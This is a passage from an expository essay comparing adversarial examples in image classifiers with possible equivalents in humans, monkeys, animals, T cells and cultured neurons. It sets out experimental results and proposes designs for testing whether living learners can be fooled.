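Images on which two robust networks disagreed were also often unrecognisable to people. The networks do differ from people here, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because engineers train classifiers to tell objects apart, not to reject images that contain no object.

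### Four robust classifiers and 1,008 images

Reznik and colleagues made images that contain recognisable forms and used much stronger networks. They took the four robust ImageNet classifiers whose accuracy under attack was given earlier (ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L) and set them against each other in all six possible pairs. They searched the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs, instead of changing pixels directly. Of the 130 numbers that determined each picture, two set the mixture of the target classes, such as lion and race car, and the other 128 controlled everything else.

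The search tried 22 pictures at a time and moved towards those on which the two classifiers disagreed most confidently. It needed only the classifiers' output probabilities, not their gradients, so gradient masking couldn't interfere. Eight classes give 56 ordered pairs of different classes, and three images for each, across six pairs of classifiers, make 1,008 images.

Sixty people saw 168 images each, without a time limit, and chose between the two target classes. Ten people judged every image. On the images made to set a classifier against another, the classifier's agreement with individual choices was at chance, while the majority of the other nine people predicted the same choices well:

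| Classifier | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6% |
| Majority of other people | 85.0–86.8% |

The way the researchers chose the images explains much of the low agreement between robust classifiers and people in the table. Suppose two classifiers each match people on 95% of two-choice questions and make their errors independently. They will disagree with each other on 9.5% of the questions, and each will match people on half of those. If an experimenter keeps only these questions, each classifier's measured agreement with people will fall from 95% to 50%.

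In the actual experiment, the two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers, so every human choice matched exactly one of them. Each pair's percentages therefore add up to 100, and the four figures in the table had to average 50%.

No classifier agreed with people clearly more often than its rivals did. Suppose one had matched people and scored 86% against each of its three rivals. Each rival would then have scored 14% against it and, if the rivals were evenly matched among themselves, averaged 38% overall. Reznik and colleagues confirmed with simulations that a classifier that matched people could have reached 85.5% to 87.9% on its own images. In the real data, the most uneven split within any pair was 57.9% to 42.1%, and none of the six splits differed reliably from an even one. Ambiguous pictures don't explain this result, because even when all ten people gave the same answer,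 the classifiers agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

The same four classifiers agreed with people more often, between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time, on images made to divide two of the others. The team also tested 17 robust classifiers that had played no part in making the images. Their average agreement with an individual person was 67.3%, compared with 81.3% between one person and another. This comparison doesn't force any classifier towards 50%, so it is better evidence of a general gap. It still favours people somewhat, because the search selected images that divide robust classifiers similar to these 17 and didn't select any to divide people.

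Greater robustness didn't bring the 17 classifiers' answers measurably closer to people's. Adversarial training makes a classifier's answers stable only within a small distance of its training photographs. A picture halfway between a lion and a race car lies far outside that range, so the training doesn't directly constrain how the classifier labels it. People still classify most such pictures consistently.

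### Comparing networks with monkeys' neurons

Behaviour shows only the final choice, and two observers can make the same choice for different reasons. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared the evidence behind the choice. They used recordings of 100 neurons from each of two macaques, in IT and in V4, an earlier area that sends signals to IT. The animals had viewed 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories.

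For two categories, say boats and cars, they found the weighted sum of an observer's responses that best separates them. This sum scores each picture on a scale from clearly a boat to clearly a car. They then correlated two observers' scores within each category. A high correlation means the boats that seem most car-like to one observer also seem most car-like to the other. Being able to tell boats from cars doesn't by itself raise the correlation, because each correlation covers only one category.

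Noise in the recordings lowers any such correlation. To correct for it, they split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and calculated

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{r_{\text{self}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{cross}}$ is the geometric mean of the correlations between halves of different observers' data, and $r_{\text{self}}$ is the geometric mean of the correlations between the two halves of each observer's data. If $r_{\text{self}}$ is 0.5 and $r_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.2, the corrected value is 0.4.

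| Observers compared | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks with monkeys | 0.27 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks much more like one another but no more like the monkeys. Experimenters should therefore be careful about treating results from several robust networks as independent evidence, because a perturbation that fools all of them may reflect a solution that the networks share but the brain does not.

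This result can hold even though robust networks are better at steering IT neurons, because steering depends on how a response changes when someone alters the picture, while Qian and colleagues compared how observers rank unaltered pictures. Wang and colleagues' analysis of prediction and control showed that a model can do well at one and badly at the other. The evidence also comes from only two animals and 200 neurons. The weighted sums are the researchers' best readout of those neurons, and a monkey's brain may use a different one.

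### What a failed transfer attack can show

Suppose that a person and a network each classify by a flat boundary, and that an image lies at an L2 distance $D$ from the person's boundary. A white-box attack on the person would need a change of length $D$. An attack computed on the network moves the image in the network's steepest direction instead. If the cosine between the two steepest directions is ρ, and ρ is positive, the transferred attack needs a length of

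$$\frac{D}{\rho}$$

With $D=2$ and ρ = 0.1, a perturbation would need a length of 20 to fool the person. An experimenter who tried lengths only up to 10 would see no errors and might call her robust, although a perturbation of length 2 in the right direction would have fooled her. If the two directions were unrelated, even a perturbation of length 30 would typically move an image with 150,528 values just 0.08 towards or away from her boundary.

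A failure therefore shows only that $D$ is larger than ρ times the length tried, and nobody knows ρ for a person. The agreement figures in the experiments above don't give ρ, because they compare answers to whole images, not the directions in which those answers change fastest. Dujmović and colleagues similarly point out that some adversarial images don't transfer even between two networks of nearly the same design, and nobody concludes from this that one network is robust or works in a fundamentally different way.

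If a perturbation fools many different networks but not people, then people probably lack the weakness those networks have in common. People could still have weaknesses that none of the networks have.

A success is stronger evidence about the person, because an error caused by a change of length 20 means that her nearest error is at most 20 away. It doesn't prove that her class boundaries are in the same places as the network's. Perturbations made with a robust network can steer people towards a chosen wrong class, but similar robust classifiers matched people only at chance on the images of Reznik and colleagues. Two systems can be sensitive to enough of the same changes for perturbations made with one to steer the other, and still classify many images differently.

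Reznik and colleagues also found that a classifier's judgments are closer to people's when the images target other classifiers than when they target it. People have had the same advantage in nearly every experiment so far, because the images they saw were optimised against something else. Kriegeskorte, one of the inventors of controversial stimuli, suggested in 2015 that each person's visual system may have its own weaknesses, which stay hidden because experimenters can't target them directly.

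## What an experiment on a living learner would have to show

An experimenter looking for weaknesses in one particular brain first has to decide what would count as finding one. The experiments on people and monkeys used different standards, from a slight preference between two pictures to a change in a neuron's firing rate.

### Four conditions

A strict claim that an animal has an adversarial example should meet four conditions:

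- The change is small by a measure fitted to the animal's senses.
- The animal gives a wrong response that it wouldn't otherwise give.
- The change has more effect than control changes of the same size.
- The effect persists when the animal looks in its normal way, for as long as it likes.

Pixel norms don't satisfy the condition on size, because they ignore what the animal can see. A mouse can't resolve stripes finer than about half a cycle per degree of its visual field (a cycle is one light and one dark stripe), while people can resolve stripes dozens of times finer. A fine-grained perturbation of 8/255 might therefore be visible to a person and leave the image on a mouse's retina unchanged. One alternative is to split the perturbation into striped patterns and weight each by how well the animal sees it:

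$$\|\delta\|_S=\sqrt{\sum_f\big(s_f\,\hat\delta_f\big)^2}$$

Here $\hat\delta_f$ is the strength of pattern $f$ in the perturbation, and $s_f$ is 1 divided by the faintest strength of that pattern the animal can detect. A single pattern at the limit of visibility then has length 1 for any species. Experimenters can measure $s_f$ by rewarding the animal for telling stripes from plain grey. This length does not account for how a busy picture hides faint patterns, so experimenters would also have to test whether the animal can tell the altered pictures from the originals.

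To call a response wrong, the experimenter needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on the animal's own judgement. The easiest way to get one is to invent the categories. The experimenter can then show the unaltered picture repeatedly to measure how often the animal misclassifies it. Random noise is too weak a control because it barely affects even a fragile network. A flipped perturbation, like the one Elsayed and colleagues used, is a closer match to the adversarial perturbation.

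### Illusions, gull chicks and beetles

The Müller-Lyer illusion fails the condition on size, although people sometimes offer visual illusions as evidence that humans have adversarial examples. Plainly visible arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one line look longer than the other. The error persists however long one looks, and turning the same arrowheads around reverses the effect, which provides a good control.

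The Necker cube is a wire-frame drawing of a cube in which people see one of two faces in front, and their perception can switch without any change to the drawing. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* compares it with adversarial examples because a slight manipulation of the drawing can favour one view. But neither view is wrong. The drawing also starts out balanced between two answers, so a small change can easily alter any classifier's answer, while an adversarial attack on a network starts from a picture with a clear answer.

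Young herring gulls peck at their parent's bill. Tinbergen and Perdeck reported in 1950 that chicks peck even more at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near its tip. Because of this result, Hailman included an extremely long, thin model in his tests for *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*. The rod is much more than a small change to a bill, and it isn't clear that pecking at it is a mistake. Inexperienced chicks peck at a wide range of objects and quickly adjust as they learn what their parents and food look like.

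The classic gull results also need careful reading. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated Tinbergen's related experiment on the red patch of the parent's bill. They note in their abstract (reproduced on a blog by Machteld, 2013) that people often cite the experiment as showing a preference for red, although the original data were different.

Male jewel beetles in Australia make a clearer mistake when they try to mate with brown beer bottles, which are shiny and dimpled like a female's wing cases. They keep trying even though they have time to inspect the bottle. But a bottle is many times larger than a beetle, and it isn't a slightly altered version of one. The bottle and the striped rod are more like the fooling images that networks label confidently, because each object exaggerates a cue that normally works and is unlike anything the animal's ancestors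 met.

### People steered by a trained opponent

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) attacked people's choices instead of their vision. They first fitted a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events, to records of people playing a simple game. They then trained a second network, the opponent, to steer this model by trial and error, and had the opponent play against new people.

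In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and the reward was a smiley face. Before each choice, the opponent decided which squares would give a reward. It tried to make people prefer one target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, although an even split of rewards might suggest 50%. In simulations, the opponent often placed the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player never saw them.

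The attack depended heavily on the model it was trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an opponent against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. That opponent achieved only 58.1% against the model of human players, compared with 76.4% for the opponent trained on the human model. The opponent trained on the human model achieved 55.2% against Q-learning. An experiment that tested people with only the Q-learning opponent would have found them much harder to steer.

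This case meets the condition on controls, at least in simulation, because the Q-learning opponent had much less effect with the same budget. But a person who prefers the square that has paid her more often isn't making a mistake. The same problem affects another of their experiments, a ten-round game in which people chose how much money to entrust to the opponent. One version of the opponent made generous early repayments and then cut them sharply. People who invested more after a generous repayment were responding sensibly.

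A third experiment produced outright errors. People had to press a key for a common signal and hold back for a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The opponent could change only the order of the signals, and it put more of the rare ones towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the 9.5 they made when the order was random. The random order is a fair control because it contains the same signals. However, the budget doesn't keep the change small, because it fixes only the number of each signal and the opponent can rearrange them freely.

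### An immune cell that misses a foreign molecule

A better match comes from the immune system. Its T cells have to tell foreign molecules from the body's own, largely by how long each molecule stays bound to the cell's receptors. Rademaker, Bengio and François (2018), in *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making*, showed that applying the fast gradient sign method to a model of this decision reproduces antagonism, a known biological effect in which weakly binding molecules stop the cell from responding to a foreign one.

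In a simple version of their model, $L$ foreign molecules bind for a time τ, and $L_a$ harmless ones bind for a shorter time $\tau_a$. The cell's response is

$$T=\frac{L\tau^4+L_a\tau_a^4}{L\tau^2+L_a\tau_a^2}$$

The numerator comes from a chemical pathway that activates the cell, and the denominator from one that restrains it. With only one kind of molecule, the number of molecules cancels out and the response depends on binding time alone. Suppose the cell reacts when the response reaches 64. If 100 foreign molecules bind for 10 seconds each, the response is 100 and the cell reacts. Adding 1,000 harmless molecules that bind for 3 seconds lowers the response to 57, so the cell fails to react even though all 100 foreign molecules are still there. Adding 1,000 that bind for half a second instead lowers it only to 98.

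The error is clear, and adding an equal number of half-second molecules as a control leaves the decision intact. Antagonism also occurs in real T cells. Whether the change is small depends on the measure. Each added molecule has little effect, but there are ten times as many added molecules as foreign ones. An L-infinity attack likewise combines many individually small changes.

| Case | Small change | Wrong response | More effect than an equal control | Persists in normal conditions |
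|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer illusion | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Altered Necker cube | yes | no | unclear | partly |
| Gull chicks and the striped rod | no | doubtful | unclear | until experience corrects it |
| Beetles and bottles | no | yes | partly | yes |
| Rewards that steer choices | only in total | no | yes, in simulation | throughout the game |
| Reordered signals | same signals, any order | yes | yes | throughout the task |
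| T cells and weak binders | for each molecule | yes | yes | yes |

The T cell's circuit has something very like adversarial examples, though nobody trained it by gradient descent on batches, so a living classifier can have them without that kind of training. Rademaker and colleagues found no antagonism by weakly bound molecules in more nonlinear versions of the model, so not every such circuit has them. A T cell is also far simpler than a brain. Among the experiments with images, Yuan and colleagues' work with monkeys came closest to meeting all four conditions, though the changes to the pictures were fairly large.

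### The cost of finding a brain's gradient

An attacker who has a network can compute its gradient for all 150,528 values of an image in one backward pass. Without a model of the brain, an experimenter could change one value at a time and measure the response $r$:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{r(x+h\,e_i)-r(x)}{h}$$

where $e_i$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. This takes about 150,000 presentations. At 0.2 seconds each, they would last 8.4 hours, or 167 hours with 20 repeats to average out the noise. The result would be one gradient for one image, and a 20-step PGD attack would need 20 of them.

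Even 20 repeats would be far too few. Suppose the best perturbation of L2 length 1 shifts a neuron's response by as much as the response normally varies from one viewing to the next, and every pixel value matters equally. Changing one value over its full range would shift the response by only 1/388 of that variation. The experimenter would need 388², or about 150,000, repeats for every value to reduce the noise to the size of this effect, and the whole measurement would take 144 years.

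It is more efficient to change every value at once, randomly up or down, and work out afterwards which changes went with stronger responses. With $n$ values, random patterns of L2 length $R$ and $N$ presentations, the cosine between the estimated direction and the true gradient is roughly

$$\rho\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n^2/(R^2N)}}$$

for the same neuron. With $R=10$, it takes 2.3 million presentations, or 127 hours, to reach a cosine of 0.1. An attack in that direction would still need a perturbation about ten times as long as the best one.

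A fitted model makes the search practical because it begins with a network that has already learned from photographs, so the recordings only have to adjust it to the individual brain. By the last day of their closed loop, Guo and colleagues had fitted theirs to about 100,000 samples. With that many presentations, the random-pattern method would give a cosine of only 0.02. Guo and colleagues' perturbations affected the neurons much more than Gaussian noise of the same size or an equally large step towards a picture from another class. Dezfouli and colleagues also relied on a fitted model, because training their opponent directly on people would have taken far too many games.

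### The number of trials

If the attack causes only a small bias, the experiment also needs a large number of test trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from a rate $p_0$ to a rate $p_1$ at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

$$\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

independent trials. For a bias of 3 points above a chance level of 50%, that is about 2,200. For the 2-point bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found at their smallest budget, it is about 4,900.

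Trials from one participant aren't fully independent, because some people choose the network's answer more often than others. If each person makes 24 choices and any two of those choices have a correlation of 0.05, the required number of trials rises by a factor of 1 + 23 × 0.05 = 2.15. Detecting the 3-point bias then takes about 4,700 trials from 195 people.

A stronger attack requires far fewer trials. If a perturbation raises the error rate from 5% to 50%, fewer than ten trials are enough to detect the effect. Fitting a better model of one brain may therefore be a better use of time than recruiting more participants to test a weak attack.

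### Teaching the same categories in different orders

To test whether batch training makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, an experimenter would have to teach similar learners the same material in different ways and then test them all with adversarial attacks. Finding an adversarial example in an animal wouldn't settle the question.

An experimenter can control the order in which an animal sees pictures, but can't make it average its learning over a batch of 256 of them. An experiment on animals can therefore test only the part of the claim about order. The effect of averaging has to be tested in artificial networks.

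The material could be short films of invented three-dimensional objects that no participant has seen before. The rule that generates the objects fixes the correct category. Each category should contain several distinct varieties, because the cluster theorems suggest that a learner's vulnerability depends on whether it keeps varieties apart or averages over them. Learners would go at random into one of four groups:

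| Order of categories | Order of film frames | What the learner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved | Shuffled | Single frames from all categories in random order, as in ordinary network training |
| Interleaved | Continuous | A few seconds of one object, then an object from another category |
| Blocked | Shuffled | All frames of one category in random order, then all frames of the next |
| Blocked | Continuous | One film after another from the same category, then the next category |

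Every group sees the same frames for the same total time, so only the order differs. As in the comparison of networks, the learners should be equally accurate on unaltered pictures. The experimenter would therefore give extra training until every learner classified, say, 85% of new unaltered pictures correctly. Blocked learners may need more of this training, so the experimenter should also report results measured before it.

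Artificial networks would learn from the same frames, in the same four orders, to the same accuracy. Some would update their weights after each frame and others after a batch. All of them should first train on ordinary scenes, since an adult animal already knows how to see.

After the lessons, the experimenter would run the loop that Guo and colleagues used, with a separate model for each learner. The learner must not find out during these rounds which answers are right, because that feedback could train it to resist the attack. Rewards for correct answers made one of Yuan and colleagues' monkeys much harder to fool. Giving rewards at random for answers to altered pictures would reduce that risk.

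Each learner should see perturbations made for its own model, for the model of another learner in its group and for the model of a learner in a different group, along with flipped versions of its own perturbations. If its own perturbations work best, the model has captured something about that individual. All learners need the same response options, because Dujmović and colleagues showed that human agreement with networks depends heavily on the options offered. The main result would be the perturbation size, in the units fitted to the species' senses, at which a learner gets half of the pictures wrong.

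The number of learners matters more in this experiment than the number of trials. To detect a difference between two groups of one standard deviation (roughly how much individuals within a group vary) with 80% power, the experimenter needs about 17 learners per group. Detecting half that difference takes about 64 per group. Two monkeys are enough to show that monkeys have adversarial examples, but too few to show that the order of learning caused them.

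### Reading the results

The pattern across groups would bear on the order of examples:

| Living learners | Networks | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Order changes vulnerability | Order changes it in the same direction | Shuffled training data could be one cause of vulnerability |
| Order changes vulnerability | Order has no effect | The brain's learning rule depends on order in a way that gradient descent doesn't |
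| Order has no effect | Order changes vulnerability | Brains may compensate for order, perhaps by replaying memories |
| Order has no effect | Order has no effect | The cause lies elsewhere |

The overall level of vulnerability is a separate result. If animals that learned from blocked, continuous films could be fooled by changes to the pictures as small as those that fool ordinary networks, then learning in sequence wouldn't be enough to protect a brain. If all four groups of animals were far more robust than all the networks, the protection would have to come from something the groups share, such as their eyes, wiring, earlier experience or learning rule. And if the networks that learned one frame at a time were as fragile as the other networks, updating after every example couldn't be the reason for the animals' advantage.

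Another drawback of using adults is that teaching them new categories probably changes how they use visual features much more than the features themselves, which they developed early in life. A null result could mean only that a few weeks of training came too late. To test how the order of experience shapes vision, an experimenter would have to control what young animals see from the time their eyes open.

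If the attack finds no errors, the experimenter also has to show that it was strong enough to find them, since a perturbation computed on a poor model of the brain can fail even when the brain is vulnerable. One way is to run the same attack on an artificial network whose design differs from the fitted model's, using only as many responses as an animal could give, with as much noise. A white-box attack on the same network then shows how much the restricted attack missed.

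Suppose the restricted attack needs perturbations of length 4 to fool this network, while a white-box attack needs only length 1. If the restricted attack finds no errors in a mouse at lengths up to 12, then at the same ratio the mouse's nearest error could still be just over 3 away. This estimate assumes that the model fits the mouse as well as it fitted the network. The experimenter can check this by comparing the predicted and measured responses to perturbed pictures, and by continuing the loop until further rounds stop making the attack stronger. If the model keeps predicting errors that the animal doesn't make, the null result is evidence about the model rather than the animal.

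### Which learners to use

No single species suits every part of the experiment:

| Learner | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| People | Large groups; they can say what a picture looks like to them | One button press per trial; a lifetime of seeing before the experiment |
| Monkeys | Neural recordings and trained judgements from the same animal | Too few animals to compare learning schedules |
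| Mice | Enough animals for groups; recordings from thousands of neurons; control over early experience | Coarse vision; slow to learn visual categories |
| Flies and young fish | Detailed wiring maps; many animals; few inputs | Simple behaviour; maps don't give the working strength of each connection |
| Cultured neurons | Control over every input from the start | Very few inputs; short-lived; unclear how much they learn |

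People are the most practical subjects for a first comparison of learning schedules, but mice are more practical if the comparison has to start early in life. Monkeys are better suited to testing whether a white-box attack on a fitted model can cause outright errors.

A fruit fly's two eyes have about 1,500 facets in total, so a search that changes one facet at a time would take 125 hours under the assumptions that gave 144 years for a photograph. Random patterns or a fitted model would shorten this further. Researchers could also turn the fly's wiring map into a simulation and compute gradients on it. They would still have to fit the simulation to recordings, because two flies with the same wiring may have learned different things.

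But an animal with few inputs may be hard to fool for that reason alone. In the linear example that explains FGSM, an aligned change has 388 times the effect of a random one for a photograph, but would have only about 39 times the effect for a fly's eyes. *Learning the principles of T cell antigen discernment* (2025) suggests that T cells may have evolved this kind of protection. By reducing molecules to their binding times, the cells may limit the number of directions an attack can come from. A robust fly would therefore provide little evidence about online learning unless networks with the same 1,500 inputs turned out to be fragile.

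### Cultured neurons

The smallest living learners are neurons growing on a chip that can stimulate them and record their activity. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected human and mouse neurons to the video game Pong in a system called DishBrain, described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. Eight electrodes encoded the ball's position in the place and rate of stimulation, which ranged from 4 to 40 pulses a second. Activity in two other regions moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, the culture received a brief, regular stimulus, and after a miss, four seconds of unpredictable stimulation.

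The cultures kept the ball in play longer as the game went on and showed signs of learning within five minutes. Cultures that received the ball's position but no feedback didn't improve. In comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses" and not intelligence in a dish.

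There appears to be no published adversarial attack on a neuronal culture. The closest tests use random disturbances. Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026), in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, converted the output of a touch sensor into electrical pulses and delivered them to organoids, small balls of human brain tissue with eight electrodes each. A computer then identified the Braille letter from the organoids' activity, with 61% accuracy for one organoid and 83% for three together. Using three also made the system more robust to random noise, missing data and outliers. As with artificial networks, robustness to random disturbances is little evidence of robustness to the worst perturbation of the same size.

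If a small change in the pulses made this system choose the wrong letter, the fault could lie in the trained classifier rather than the neurons. The organoid only transforms the signal, and a support vector machine, trained in the usual way on recorded responses, chooses the letter. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, call this arrangement reservoir computing. The neurons may change too, as *Repetitive training enhances the pattern recognition capability of cultured neural networks* found, but its accuracy figures also come from a model outside the culture that reads the responses.

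DishBrain is a better target because the culture's own activity moves the paddle, with no trained classifier in between. An experimenter could hold the ball's position fixed, slightly change the stimulation rate at one electrode at a time, and record how the paddle's movement shifts. With eight electrodes, 20 repeats and two seconds per trial, this would take just over five minutes. The feedback would have to be off, since five minutes of play is long enough for a culture to learn. The experimenter would then use the eight measurements to construct the most harmful change and compare its effect with that of random changes of the same size.

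A model of a culture has to be fitted quickly, because the culture soon changes and a model fitted over many weeks might no longer describe it. Liu and colleagues' organoids remain active for up to about 100 days under good conditions, and Patel and colleagues warn that cultures are sensitive to contamination, ageing and changes in their surroundings.

Cultures would also allow a cleaner comparison of learning schedules than animals do. An experimenter could grow dozens from the same line of cells, give half the ball positions in mixed order and half in blocks, and know everything each culture had ever received as input. But with eight inputs, the aligned change in the linear example has only 2.8 times the effect of a random one, so all the cultures might look robust, and so might networks trained on the same eight inputs.
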